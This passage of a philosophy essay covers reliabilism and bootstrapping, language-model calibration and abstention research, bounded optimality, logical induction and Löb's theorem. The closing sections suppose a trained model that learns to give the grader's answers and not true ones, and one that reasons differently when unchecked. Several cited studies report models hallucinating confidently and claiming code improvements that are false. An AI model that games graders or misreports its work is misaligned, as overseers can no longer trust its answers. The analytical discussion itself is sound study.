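5. So the gauge is reliable.

If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, each step seems justified. Her eyesight is reliable, which justifies the first belief, and the gauge is reliable, which justifies the second. The third and fourth follow from beliefs she already has, and the last is an ordinary generalization. Yet she has not tested the gauge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. A driver whose gauge was wrong on 9.5% of days could reason the same way for 200 days and record 200 successes, although about 19 of the readings would be wrong.

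In case a reliabilist blames the generalization in the last step, Titelbaum gives a version that doesn't need one. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading then lets her deduce that it is always right. Goldman's added condition, that other information can undermine a reliably formed belief, doesn't help either. Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge, and Titelbaum thinks that counting her mere lack of evidence for it as a reason to doubt it would be contrary to the spirit of reliabilism.

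He objects that Roxanne is conducting what he calls a no-lose investigation. Before she begins, she can know that if the gauge is reliable she will end up justified in thinking so, and that if it isn't she will find no evidence against it. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The jester is a ladies' man and every story is true, but it would be absurd for the king to conclude anything from them.

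We can see where Roxanne goes wrong by assigning degrees of confidence to her beliefs. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that any given reading is right, and that which reading she sees is no evidence about the gauge's accuracy. When she sees "full", she should be 90% confident that the tank is full, and therefore 90% confident that the reading matches the tank. After 100 days, she should expect about 90 matches, exactly as she did before she started. She gets a perfect record only by treating each 90% confidence as outright belief and then ignoring the 10% chance of error. Keeping track of her confidence avoids the absurd result, but it doesn't explain what entitled her to start at 90%.

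### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, not just for reliabilism. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), he imagines testing his colour vision by having someone hold up cards. The first card looks red, so he believes it is red and concludes that his colour vision worked. He does the same with the other cards and infers that his colour vision is reliable. Pollock's norm, which permits someone to believe that a thing is red if it looks red and she has no reason to think otherwise, allows every step until the last. An internalist who accepts that norm therefore has the same problem as Goldman.

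In *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) retells another of Cohen's examples, which doesn't involve a record. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This can't be a good way to reassure him, because a white table under red lights would look red too. Suppose that before they looked, there was a 50% chance that the table was red, a 49% chance that it was white in ordinary light, and a 1% chance that it was white under red lights. Once they see that it looks red, the chance that it is white under red lights rises to 1/51, or about 2%, so the appearance that was supposed to rule out this possibility has roughly doubled its probability.

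To block such reasoning, we could require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this requirement leads to an ancient sceptical puzzle, the problem of the criterion. If we must establish that a source is reliable before trusting it, and can establish that only from things we already know, we need another source first. The same requirement applies to that source, and we have a limited number of sources. James Van Cleve concluded that a theory of knowledge must either allow bootstrapping or lead to scepticism.

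### Alston on circular arguments

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I am relying on perception. A photograph doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at it. Even a science that could deduce the goldfinch's position from general laws would depend on past observations.

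A person might check a sample of their perceptual beliefs, find that 97% are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. But anyone who accepts the premises of this argument already trusts perception in practice. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity because "perception is reliable" is not one of the premises. He thought it probably affects any argument for the reliability of perception, memory, introspection or reasoning.

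He held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that a perceptual belief is justified when it comes from experience in the usual way and the believer has no good reason to doubt it. She can then be justified in accepting each premise without already having a justified belief that perception is reliable, and she can infer that conclusion from the premises. The argument can't persuade someone who doubts their senses, because they will doubt the premises too. But it could reassure someone who trusts their senses in practice and wonders whether they have any reason to.

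Alston later admitted that this offers little to a person choosing between sources. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a person can use its own record to show that it is, in the same way. He wrote that telling someone this offers them "a stone instead of bread". Thomas Reid made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he compared the procedure to asking a man whether he is honest.

Alston's defence therefore works for a criterion of justification, but not as a procedure for deciding what to believe. If perception is reliable and crystal balls are not, only the circular argument for perception justifies its conclusion. But both arguments conclude that their own source is reliable, so a person wondering which source to trust cannot use them to decide.

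### Forbidding self-support

Vogel proposed a ban on justifying the belief that a rule is reliable by applying that same rule. Cohen objects that the ban is hard to limit to the bad step. Suppose an oracle tells him that if his colour vision ever works ten times in a row, it is reliable. If bootstrapping entitles him to believe that it has worked ten times in a row, he can deduce that it is reliable. The ban must either forbid this simple deduction or permit a conclusion as absurd as the original. Vogel's version also covers beliefs that support the conclusion, so it rules out the belief that the first card is red.

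Jonathan Weisberg suggested that a chain of reasoning cannot support a conclusion if its starting premises do not support that conclusion by themselves. "The card looks red" is not by itself evidence that one's colour vision is working, so reasoning from that premise cannot support that conclusion. Cohen replies that under this rule he could know that the card looks red and that it is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's rule prohibits too much reasoning, and that weaker restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism from Vogel's argument.

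The dispute over the exact rule matters less to someone who wants to estimate her own reliability, because she can ask what she would have seen if the source had been unreliable. If she would have seen the same thing, she has learned nothing about its reliability. This test also explains why some apparently circular investigations are worth carrying out, which a ban on using a source to assess itself does not. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes a witness who merely declares that he is reliable from one who provides a rich body of testimony. Using the second witness's testimony to judge his reliability need not be viciously circular if we do it critically. He might have contradicted himself, for instance, so if he didn't, that is some evidence that he is reliable.

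*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) likewise argues, with qualifications, that using a questionable source to evaluate itself is not especially illegitimate. *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* takes a harder line, arguing that the premises of a circular argument never pass their justification on to its conclusion. But even the critical kind of self-examination is limited. Cohen points out that if red things always looked green to him, his test with the cards would not reveal it. Checking for consistency is much better at exposing errors that vary between occasions than at exposing a steady bias.

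### Checks from outside

For a fuel gauge, there is a much better option. Suppose Roxanne thinks it equally likely that her gauge is right 90.5% of the time or 72.5% of the time. A hundred more readings would leave her at even odds. But if she compares twenty readings with an accurate dipstick and eighteen agree, the odds in favour of the better gauge become

(0.905¹⁸ × 0.095²) / (0.725¹⁸ × 0.275²) ≈ 6.5

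so she should be about 87% confident that she has the better one. Titelbaum complains that philosophers who demand an "independent" check seldom explain what that means. For Roxanne's purposes, a check is useful if it is more likely to agree with the gauge when the gauge is right than when it is wrong. A dipstick whose marks she had copied from the gauge would fail this test.

Roxanne still has to look at the dipstick, and she has no similar way to check her eyesight. At some point she must rely on habits she didn't choose, like those Goldman's creature starts with. This may be a serious problem for a theory meant to justify everything, but it is a smaller one for a person with a particular question. Roxanne doubts her gauge, not her eyes, so she can use the dipstick to check the gauge. Norman the clairvoyant can check his hunches against the newspapers in the same way.

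### Calibration and discrimination

The most thorough measurements of how well a reasoner can judge its own answers come from research on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, record its confidence in each answer, and compare the results with an answer key. This check isn't always independent, because some tests use another language model as the grader, and it may accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

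A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses it alongside AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

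The two can come apart completely. Imagine three models that each answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, getting 45 of the easy ones right and 25 of the hard ones. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers. The last column gives each model's score if it answers when its confidence is above 75% and otherwise abstains, with the same points as before:

| Confidence on easy, hard questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Score |
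|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70%, 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90%, 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 30 |
| 99%, 95% | 0.27 | 0.74 | −20 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to answer. The third is badly overconfident, but anyone with its record could read its "99%" as 90% and its "95%" as 50%, and it would then do as well as the second. A record of past results can correct the calibration of a score, but it can't supply information that the score lacks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats finding an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations.

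### What the early experiments found

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters beside them. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

The researchers next had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. When the largest model rated an answer above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Its judgments on short-answer questions improved when it could compare five of its own attempts before judging one. But models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own than when they came from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are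 the ones it rates as plausible.

In a further experiment, models were trained to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. The model attempted each training question 30 times and was trained to predict the share of attempts that were correct. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.61 for supplying the last word of a passage to 0.93 for arithmetic, with 0.69 for writing short programs.

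On that last task, the model's predictions were far too pessimistic. Their average squared error was 0.43, whereas predicting 50% every time would have given 0.25. Training on examples from that task along with others reduced the error to 0.11. The model's estimates of its own reliability were good for the kind of question on which it had received feedback but could be misleading on other kinds, just as a gauge that a person has checked only in summer may be wrong in winter.

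### Reinforcement learning and calibration

Modern language models are trained first on text and then in further stages that usually include reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward outputs more likely. The first stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason. This training penalizes a model more when it gave a lower probability to the text that actually came next. If the model could reduce the penalty just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would tend to make that change. Reinforcement learning has no such tendency unless the reward creates one.

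The results fit this explanation. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated, but that flattening their probabilities by the same amount on three different tests largely restored calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

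The problem persists in later models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that later training significantly degrades calibration. It cites evidence that the confidence that models trained to follow instructions state in words is better calibrated than their underlying probabilities, but still tends to be too high.

Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models that reason at length before answering initially state a narrow range of confidence levels. Reinforcement learning that rewards good calibration can do little to correct this, because a model that rarely states lower confidence is rarely rewarded for doing so. Training each model on confidence targets derived from its own repeated attempts before reinforcement learning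 improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks.

A record of a model's past over- or underconfidence can improve its calibration without further training. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence in a series of answers and gave them scores that rewarded honest estimates. They then placed a summary of each model's past over- or underconfidence before new questions. Across four models and three benchmarks, this cut average calibration error by 58% compared with no correction. The method is close to what Norman would do with his newspapers, and it also depends on somebody who knows the right answers.

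### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think that models produce confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, partly because of how people grade the models' answers. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. On most tests, guessing would have been the best policy. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way or gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

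"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when the probability of being right is greater than *t*. The scoring used for the gauge is this rule with *t* set to 75%. Teaching a model with this rule would give it an external standard, since the probability of being right is a fact about how often the model is right. It would also give the model a procedure, which it could follow only if it had some estimate of that probability.

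*Answer or Abstain* (2026) works out how much the option to abstain can help a learner that must learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. When one of the available rules is correct, as in the mushroom picker's case, the option can at most halve the worst-case shortfall from a perfect score if the target is 75%, and reduce it by at most a factor of five if the target is 90%.

Models respond to stated targets, but not very accurately. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which large models abstained more often as the target rose, but the 2024 model GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the target was 10%. In other experiments the paper reviews, the wording of the option to abstain could matter more than the size of the penalty. Adding the target to the question during reinforcement learning did not solve the problem, because the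 resulting decisions were insensitive to the target.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from combining the steps. Models chose better when researchers had them answer the question, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score separately. So a model may have a usable estimate of its reliability but fail to act on it, much as the experts did worse than Goldberg's rule when they tried to improve on it.

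*Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) tested more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on making computer code run faster. In the control condition, the models always edited code that they could not usefully improve. When warned of a penalty based on a 90% confidence target, the Claude and GPT models left such code alone 53% of the time on average, and the Gemini models 27%. The warning did not make any model hold back when a real improvement was available, but more than half of the pointless edits remained. Ordinary tests would have missed these edits, because the code still worked and only the claimed improvement was false.

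### Access from the inside

A model could predict its own successes without any special access to itself, just by learning which questions are hard, as a teacher can predict which problems a class will get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's. Because the models differed in which questions they could answer, general difficulty could not explain the whole result, but the advantage was small.

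Later research has looked inside the models. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's internal activity contains information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reveal. In 2026, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts when models abstain and, in one model, helps cause the abstention. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model before and after calibration training and reaches a similar view. After training, the model had low confidence in most of its errors, and its reasoning was as accurate as before. The model changed internally mainly in its final layers, which suggests that training taught it to express a signal it already had.

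This is modest evidence for something like introspection, since the model's reports can come to depend on an internal state that tracks its mistakes. But it gives internalism little support. Before training, the model contained this information, but its stated confidence did not reflect it well. Researchers identified the state as a sign of error by comparing it with an answer key. An internal state that precedes mistakes feels and functions like any other until something outside it establishes what it predicts.

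A reasoner can sometimes detect its own unreliability by answering the same question several times. Kalai's three birthdays could not all be right, so the answers alone showed that the model was unreliable on that question. When the researchers asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, although the answer is 1. The disagreement again revealed a problem, but if all ten answers had been 2, they would have looked like ten successes, just as Cohen's cards would if his colour vision had a consistent fault.

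### One answer at a time

Calibration describes a group of answers, and even a perfectly calibrated model makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues explain why to expect mistakes after the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated model at that stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it can't work out an arbitrary date from the rest of the text. A later system could avoid these errors by abstaining, but it would have to distinguish the dates it had learned from those it was making up.

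A reasoner can also score well on average while following a bad policy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that answering beats abstaining on everything exactly when accuracy on the attempted questions exceeds the target. With a target of 75%, the unaided gauge passes this test because it is right on 90.5% of days, but the reasoner still loses points by believing it on the days that her check flags. Similarly, a model could earn a positive score while answering many questions on which it should have abstained.

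A guaranteed limit on a model's overall error rate can also leave it unreliable on the questions it chooses to answer. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a method related to conformal prediction to set how much a model's repeated attempts at a question must agree before it answers. The method keeps the chance of a wrong answer below a chosen limit, averaged over the questions used to set the threshold and one new question. Abstentions count as successes in this average, so with a limit of 5%, a model that answered only a fifth of the questions could be wrong on a quarter of those it answered.

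If a calibrated model gives 95% confidence to each of 20 answers, on average one will be wrong, and the model's confidence won't show which. A further check may catch some of the errors, as the tap on the glass does, and the model can then lower its confidence in the answers that fail. But the instrument is still stuck on about 2% of the days that pass the tap, and on those days the reasoner is properly 94% confident in a reading that is no more reliable than a coin toss.

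## What an embedded artificial agent must add to reliabilism

By building a gauge whose needle never sticks, a manufacturer could help this reasoner more than any further self-examination would. Her beliefs would become more accurate even if she never learned why. Designers of artificial agents can likewise find reasoning processes that usually give right answers and install them, and the agent can run them without ever asking whether they are reliable. If that is enough, the agent doesn't need to add anything to reliabilism, because its designer has already applied the standard of reliability.

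### Leaving reliability to the designer

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave designers an exact standard. They began with perfect rationality, on which an agent always does whatever has the highest expected value given what it has observed. No real machine can be perfectly rational in an interesting environment, because working out the best act takes time. A chess program could find the best move in any position by searching every line of play to the end, but its clock would run out first. Having the program first work out how long to think does not solve the problem, since that calculation also takes time and may be harder than choosing the move.

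They therefore evaluated whole programs instead of single acts. Suppose a designer has a machine *M*, a range of environments *E* with a probability for each, and a way of scoring what happens. The value *V* of a program *l* is its average score when *M* runs it in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher value:

*V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*l*′, *M*, *E*) for every program *l*′ that *M* can run

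A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one always meets this standard. The score is the designer's measure, and the program need not represent it.

This standard also avoids a difficulty in Goldman's account of the right procedure, which seemed to favour believing a long list of true propositions whatever the circumstances. Many propositions that are true in one environment would be false in the others, so the list's average score would be low, and a long enough list would not fit in the machine.

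Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose that it has three recognition programs, and that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds:

| Time needed | Accuracy if it finishes | Letters sorted correctly if run alone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 16% |
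| 5 seconds | 50% | 25% |
| 7 seconds | 70% | 21% |

The most accurate program is not the best one to install, because it finishes in time for only 30% of letters. Running the two-second program and then the five-second one also sorts 25% correctly, and no combination does better. In a simulation with more realistic figures, a well-chosen sequence of recognition programs did about 7% better than the best single program on the same hardware.

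An agent with limited time therefore needs a stopping rule as well as reliable processes. The sorter stops when a signal announces the next letter, and acts on the answer of the best program that has finished. If no signal is available, a designer can set an "aspiration level", the quality of answer at which the machine stops. Russell and Subramanian also describe a universal program, which runs in turn the best programs for deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds, and so on. On a machine a few times faster, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline, but it too needs a signal or an aspiration level to stop at the right time. A stopping rule must take little time to apply, or the agent will spend its time deciding when to stop.

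The sorter also stores a figure for the quality of each recognition program, which it needs to choose which answer to act on. Even this very simple agent therefore uses estimates of its own reliability, although it never checks whether they are correct.

### Pollock's procedural epistemology

In *Epistemology*, Pollock separates the kind of justification that turns true belief into knowledge from the kind that concerns "the directing of one's own cognition". He thought reliabilists were probably describing the first kind. He called the study of the second kind *procedural epistemology* and treated it as part of designing a rational thinker. He wanted rules for real agents, with limited memory and reasoning power, and complained that philosophers usually wrote rules for ideal ones.

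He also doubted that philosophers could tell what their own rules implied in complicated cases, so in 1985 he began OSCAR, a computer system that reasons by the rules he gave it, to see what they led to. OSCAR uses defeasible reasoning, in which later information, such as the fact that the lights are red, can overturn a conclusion without showing that any premise was false.

Pollock reports that such systems almost always go wrong at first in complex cases. His early rules failed on arguments that give a reason to reject one of their own steps. For instance, if a newspaper reports that its own reports are usually wrong, believing the report gives a reader a reason not to believe it. He found that such arguments came up surprisingly often in reasoning about ordinary subjects. In the 1990s he replaced his theory of how they work, then became dissatisfied with the replacement and proposed another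 in 2002.

Running a set of rules shows whether a machine can follow them and what it will conclude, but not whether the conclusions are true. Pollock compared OSCAR's conclusions with his own judgment of what was rational. In his chapter *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, he accepts a more external test, saying that we should evaluate a system for forming beliefs by how well it helps the whole agent achieve its design goal. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's standard. He also repeats his argument that reliability cannot itself be an input to a norm that directs reasoning, and extends it to every possible thinker, including machines.

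The two positions fit together if the designer applies the external standard and the agent follows rules whose inputs are available when the program runs. The agent needs such rules because no programmer can implement "accept the reading if the gauge is sound" unless something inside the machine varies with the state of the gauge. But this requirement is weaker than the one internalists want, since the input may be a number from a camera or a sensor, and the agent need not be able to tell whether the number is accurate.

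### Where the designer's answer runs out

Pollock's chapter illustrates what happens when an agent relies only on installed processes. People can predict the path of a ball almost instantly, without conscious calculation, using what he calls a "quick and inflexible" module. The module is fast because it assumes nothing will interfere with the ball's flight, so its prediction will be wrong if the ball is about to hit a telephone pole. Explicit reasoning is much slower but can take the pole into account, and in Pollock's account it monitors the modules and overrides them when necessary. He thought many animals might manage with modules alone.

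A change in the environment can also make an installed process harmful. Suppose a designer builds an agent that always believes the gauge, which is a good policy while the needle sticks on only 10% of days. If damp gets into the casing and the needle starts to stick on half the days, the policy loses points, but an agent that never examines its processes will keep following it.

Another agent might compare 20 readings with a dipstick every so often, and stop believing the gauge if five or more are wrong. It would reject the original gauge in about 4% of these checks and the damp one in about 68%. The agent will sometimes reject a good gauge or keep a bad one, but it is likely to stop relying on the damp gauge within a few checks.

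A defender of the designer's approach can reply that an agent with a dipstick is just an agent with a different program. If the designer considered environments in which gauges deteriorate, the bounded-optimal program may well include checks. I think this is right, so bounded optimality needs no addition as a standard for judging programs. But the designer can apply that standard only to changes she has foreseen and given some probability. An agent that will meet other changes needs a general way to notice that a process has started to fail.

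Russell and Subramanian prove a result for designers who have to learn how good their processes are. If each learned process is within ε of the best one that takes the same time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most *e*, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by no more than

ε + 2*e*

For example, with an ε of 0.02 and an *e* of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The result assumes that the environment does not change and that the learning takes place outside the agent. In their conclusion, they call the first assumption too restrictive because what an agent learns may affect the situations it meets later. For instance, if drivers follow an agent's advice to avoid a busy road, the road may no longer be busy. They add that a learning agent whose program is too small may never settle on a stable design and may have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

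Being able to revise one's processes does not always help. The experts who tried to improve on Goldberg's diagnostic rule did worse than the rule, and a mail sorter that second-guessed well-tested software would probably do worse too. An agent should have this ability if its environment may change or it will face tasks it has not been tested on. Even then, like Goldman's creature, it has to start with habits it did not choose.

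Pollock gave examples of people revising how they think. Students learn to do the easy questions in an exam first. Most people who avoid the gambler's fallacy (for example, expecting heads because a coin has just landed tails several times) cannot say exactly what is wrong with it. They have learned that reasoning that way gets them into trouble. Pollock thought an agent should be able to decide what to think about next, but not to make itself believe something because it wants to. He did not know where the limits should be between these two cases.

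### Which reliability figure to use

An agent that chooses among processes has to compare them, and the generality problem arises again because each belief belongs to many process types. Pollock's theory of probability has a usable rule for this, the "statistical syllogism". An agent may conclude that a particular *G* is an *F* if it knows that the probability of a *G* being an *F* is above 50%, and a higher probability gives it a stronger reason. But the agent loses this reason if it learns that the thing is also an *H*, and that things that are both *G* and *H* are less likely to be *F*. Both rules apply only to properties that people can sensibly generalize about.

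On this account, "this is a reading from the gauge, and 90.5% of such readings are right" is a good reason to believe today's reading. If the agent taps the glass and the needle doesn't tremble, the agent can no longer use that figure, because only 66% of readings on such days are right. The agent can use a broad process type until it learns that the case belongs to a narrower one with a lower figure, so it does not have to find the one correct type.

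Sometimes an agent has figures for two narrower types but none for cases that belong to both. Suppose that 60% of a program's answers are right overall, along with 70% of those it gives quickly and 75% of those about geography. Probability theory alone does not settle how often its quick answers about geography are right. Pollock proved that, among all the ways the proportions could turn out in a very large population, nearly all give a value close to

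*rs*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*)

where *a* is the overall figure and *r* and *s* are the figures for the two types. Here that is 0.21/0.255, or about 82%. He thought it reasonable to expect this value until there was evidence against it. The estimate would be much too high if the two types raised accuracy for the same reason, for instance because most of the quick answers were easy geography questions. An agent should replace it with an actual count as soon as it can.

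An agent that has to accept, reject or compare answers needs reliability estimates, and each estimate should be labeled with the process type it describes. If the label is "90.5% of this gauge's readings last year" rather than just "90.5%", the agent can tell when the figure might stop applying.

### Logical induction

So far the agent's errors have come from the world outside it, but an agent with limited computation can also be unsure about mathematics. For example, it may know a program's code but not have time to run it and find the output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a criterion for handling such uncertainty and an algorithm that meets it.

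The reasoner in this theory publishes a price every day for each sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75% confidence. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes more and more theorems. Traders buy or sell shares in response to the prices. A trader can be any strategy that a program can compute on day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, as long as small changes in price lead to small changes in its orders.

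A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence. To assess a trader on day *n*, we total the value of its cash and shares in each world that the theorems published so far have not visibly ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if these totals, over all days and all such worlds, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the reasoner.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 11, the trader has never risked more than $5. After that, every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. The reasoner therefore fails the criterion.

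No finite record of a reasoner's prices can confirm or refute that it meets the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days makes no difference to whether a reasoner meets it. A reasoner that meets the criterion could therefore publish nonsense for the first million days, while one that published excellent prices for a million days would fail if it priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents ever after. By contrast, a single black swan would refute the birdwatcher's hypothesis that all swans are white.

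The researchers know that their algorithm meets it because they proved that it does. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It goes through a list of all the permitted traders, considering more of them each day.
2. It combines their orders into those of a single "supertrader".
3. It looks for prices at which the supertrader would make essentially no trades.
4. It publishes those prices.

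No trader can exploit these prices, because the algorithm combines the traders into a supertrader that could exploit the prices if any one of them could, and the supertrader cannot.

The third step depends on the rule about small changes. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not, it would trade at every price. If its orders must change gradually as the price changes, there is some price in between at which it does neither. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the reasoner's prices approach 50 cents.

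This pairs a criterion with a procedure much more informatively than reliabilism does. The criterion concerns an infinite future that the reasoner can never inspect, but the algorithm needs only the theorems published so far and a list of programs. One useful consequence is that if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner will eventually become confident, for each new input, that the output will be one of these, long before anyone could run the program on it.

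The algorithm sacrifices practicality for these general guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it wastes computing resources and does not decide what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that may take. It therefore lacks the mail sorter's main advantage of having an answer ready when the next letter arrives. Its guarantees also depend on the process that publishes theorems. If that process published false but consistent statements about arithmetic, the reasoner would learn to believe them.

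### Why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

An agent that plans ahead has to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached. The problem is greater for an agent that can modify itself, because it must decide whether to trust a future version that may reason better than it does. Demski and Garrabrant count this among the problems faced by Emmy, the agent inside her world, but not by Alexei. It would be reassuring if the agent could prove that all its later conclusions would be true.

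Suppose that the agent accepts only what it can prove in a theory *T*, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. To prove its reasoning sound, it would have to prove in *T*, for every sentence *P*, that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove this only for sentences that it already proves. The result follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

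1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".
2. Add "not *P*" to *T* as a further axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *P*.
3. If *T* does not prove *P*, the enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "not *P*" would give a proof of *P* in *T*. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must therefore be inconsistent.
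5. So "not *P*" leads to a contradiction in *T*, which means that *T* proves *P*.

If *T* proved its own soundness for every sentence, it would therefore prove every sentence, including "0 = 1". The agent could prove *T* sound in a stronger theory, but it would then rely on that theory, which has the same limitation. If the agent approved only successors whose reasoning it could prove sound for every sentence, it would have to reject one that reasoned exactly as it does.

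This is a good reason not to require an agent to prove its future reasoning sound, but the agent may still have grounds to trust that reasoning. A reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion becomes nearly certain that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length.

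It also comes to trust its own later estimates. If *X* is a quantity it is unsure about, E*ₙ* is its estimate on day *n*, and *m* is a later day, then as *n* increases,

E*ₙ*(*X*) ≈ E*ₙ*(E*ₘ*(*X*))

Its present estimate is close to what it expects its later estimate to be. It does not foresee that further thought will push its opinion in a particular direction, whereas the woman in the café could foresee this when she planned to conditionalize. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same group, lists the reasoner's strong trust in its own reasoning among the properties that follow from the criterion.

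This property is not by itself evidence of reliability. A dogmatist who is 90% confident of something and expects never to change his mind satisfies the equation. The logical inductor's trust in its later estimates is reasonable because those estimates will also meet the rest of the criterion. The theorem covers only later results of the same algorithm, so an agent that has rewritten itself cannot rely on it.

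In practice, mistakes in applying sound rules may be a greater danger than unsound rules. Pollock points out that mathematicians hesitate to accept a complicated proof, even though each step is a simple deduction, because they have learned that people make mistakes in long proofs. If a reasoner carries out each step correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step proof without a mistake only about 37% of the time, even if its rules have been proved sound.

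An agent therefore needs defeasible grounds for trusting its later reasoning, such as a record of how often conclusions of the same kind have held up when checked. Before replacing part of itself, it could try the old and new versions on problems whose answers can be checked independently, and keep the old version in case the new one fails. This test assumes that the new version will reason the same way when nobody is checking.

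### Aiming at the truth or at the grader

That assumption matters for modern language models, because much of their training consists of such tests. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automatic grader that scores a model's outputs. Training on this external standard might install a procedure for finding answers that the grader will accept, rather than the procedure for finding true answers that a designer might hope for.

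A model that always gives the true answer and one that always gives the grader's answer earn the same score if the grader is always right. If the grader's answer key is wrong on five questions in every hundred, and the second model can work out the key's answers, the first model scores 95 and the second scores 100. The truthful model never scores higher, but training might still produce it if truthfulness is easier to learn.

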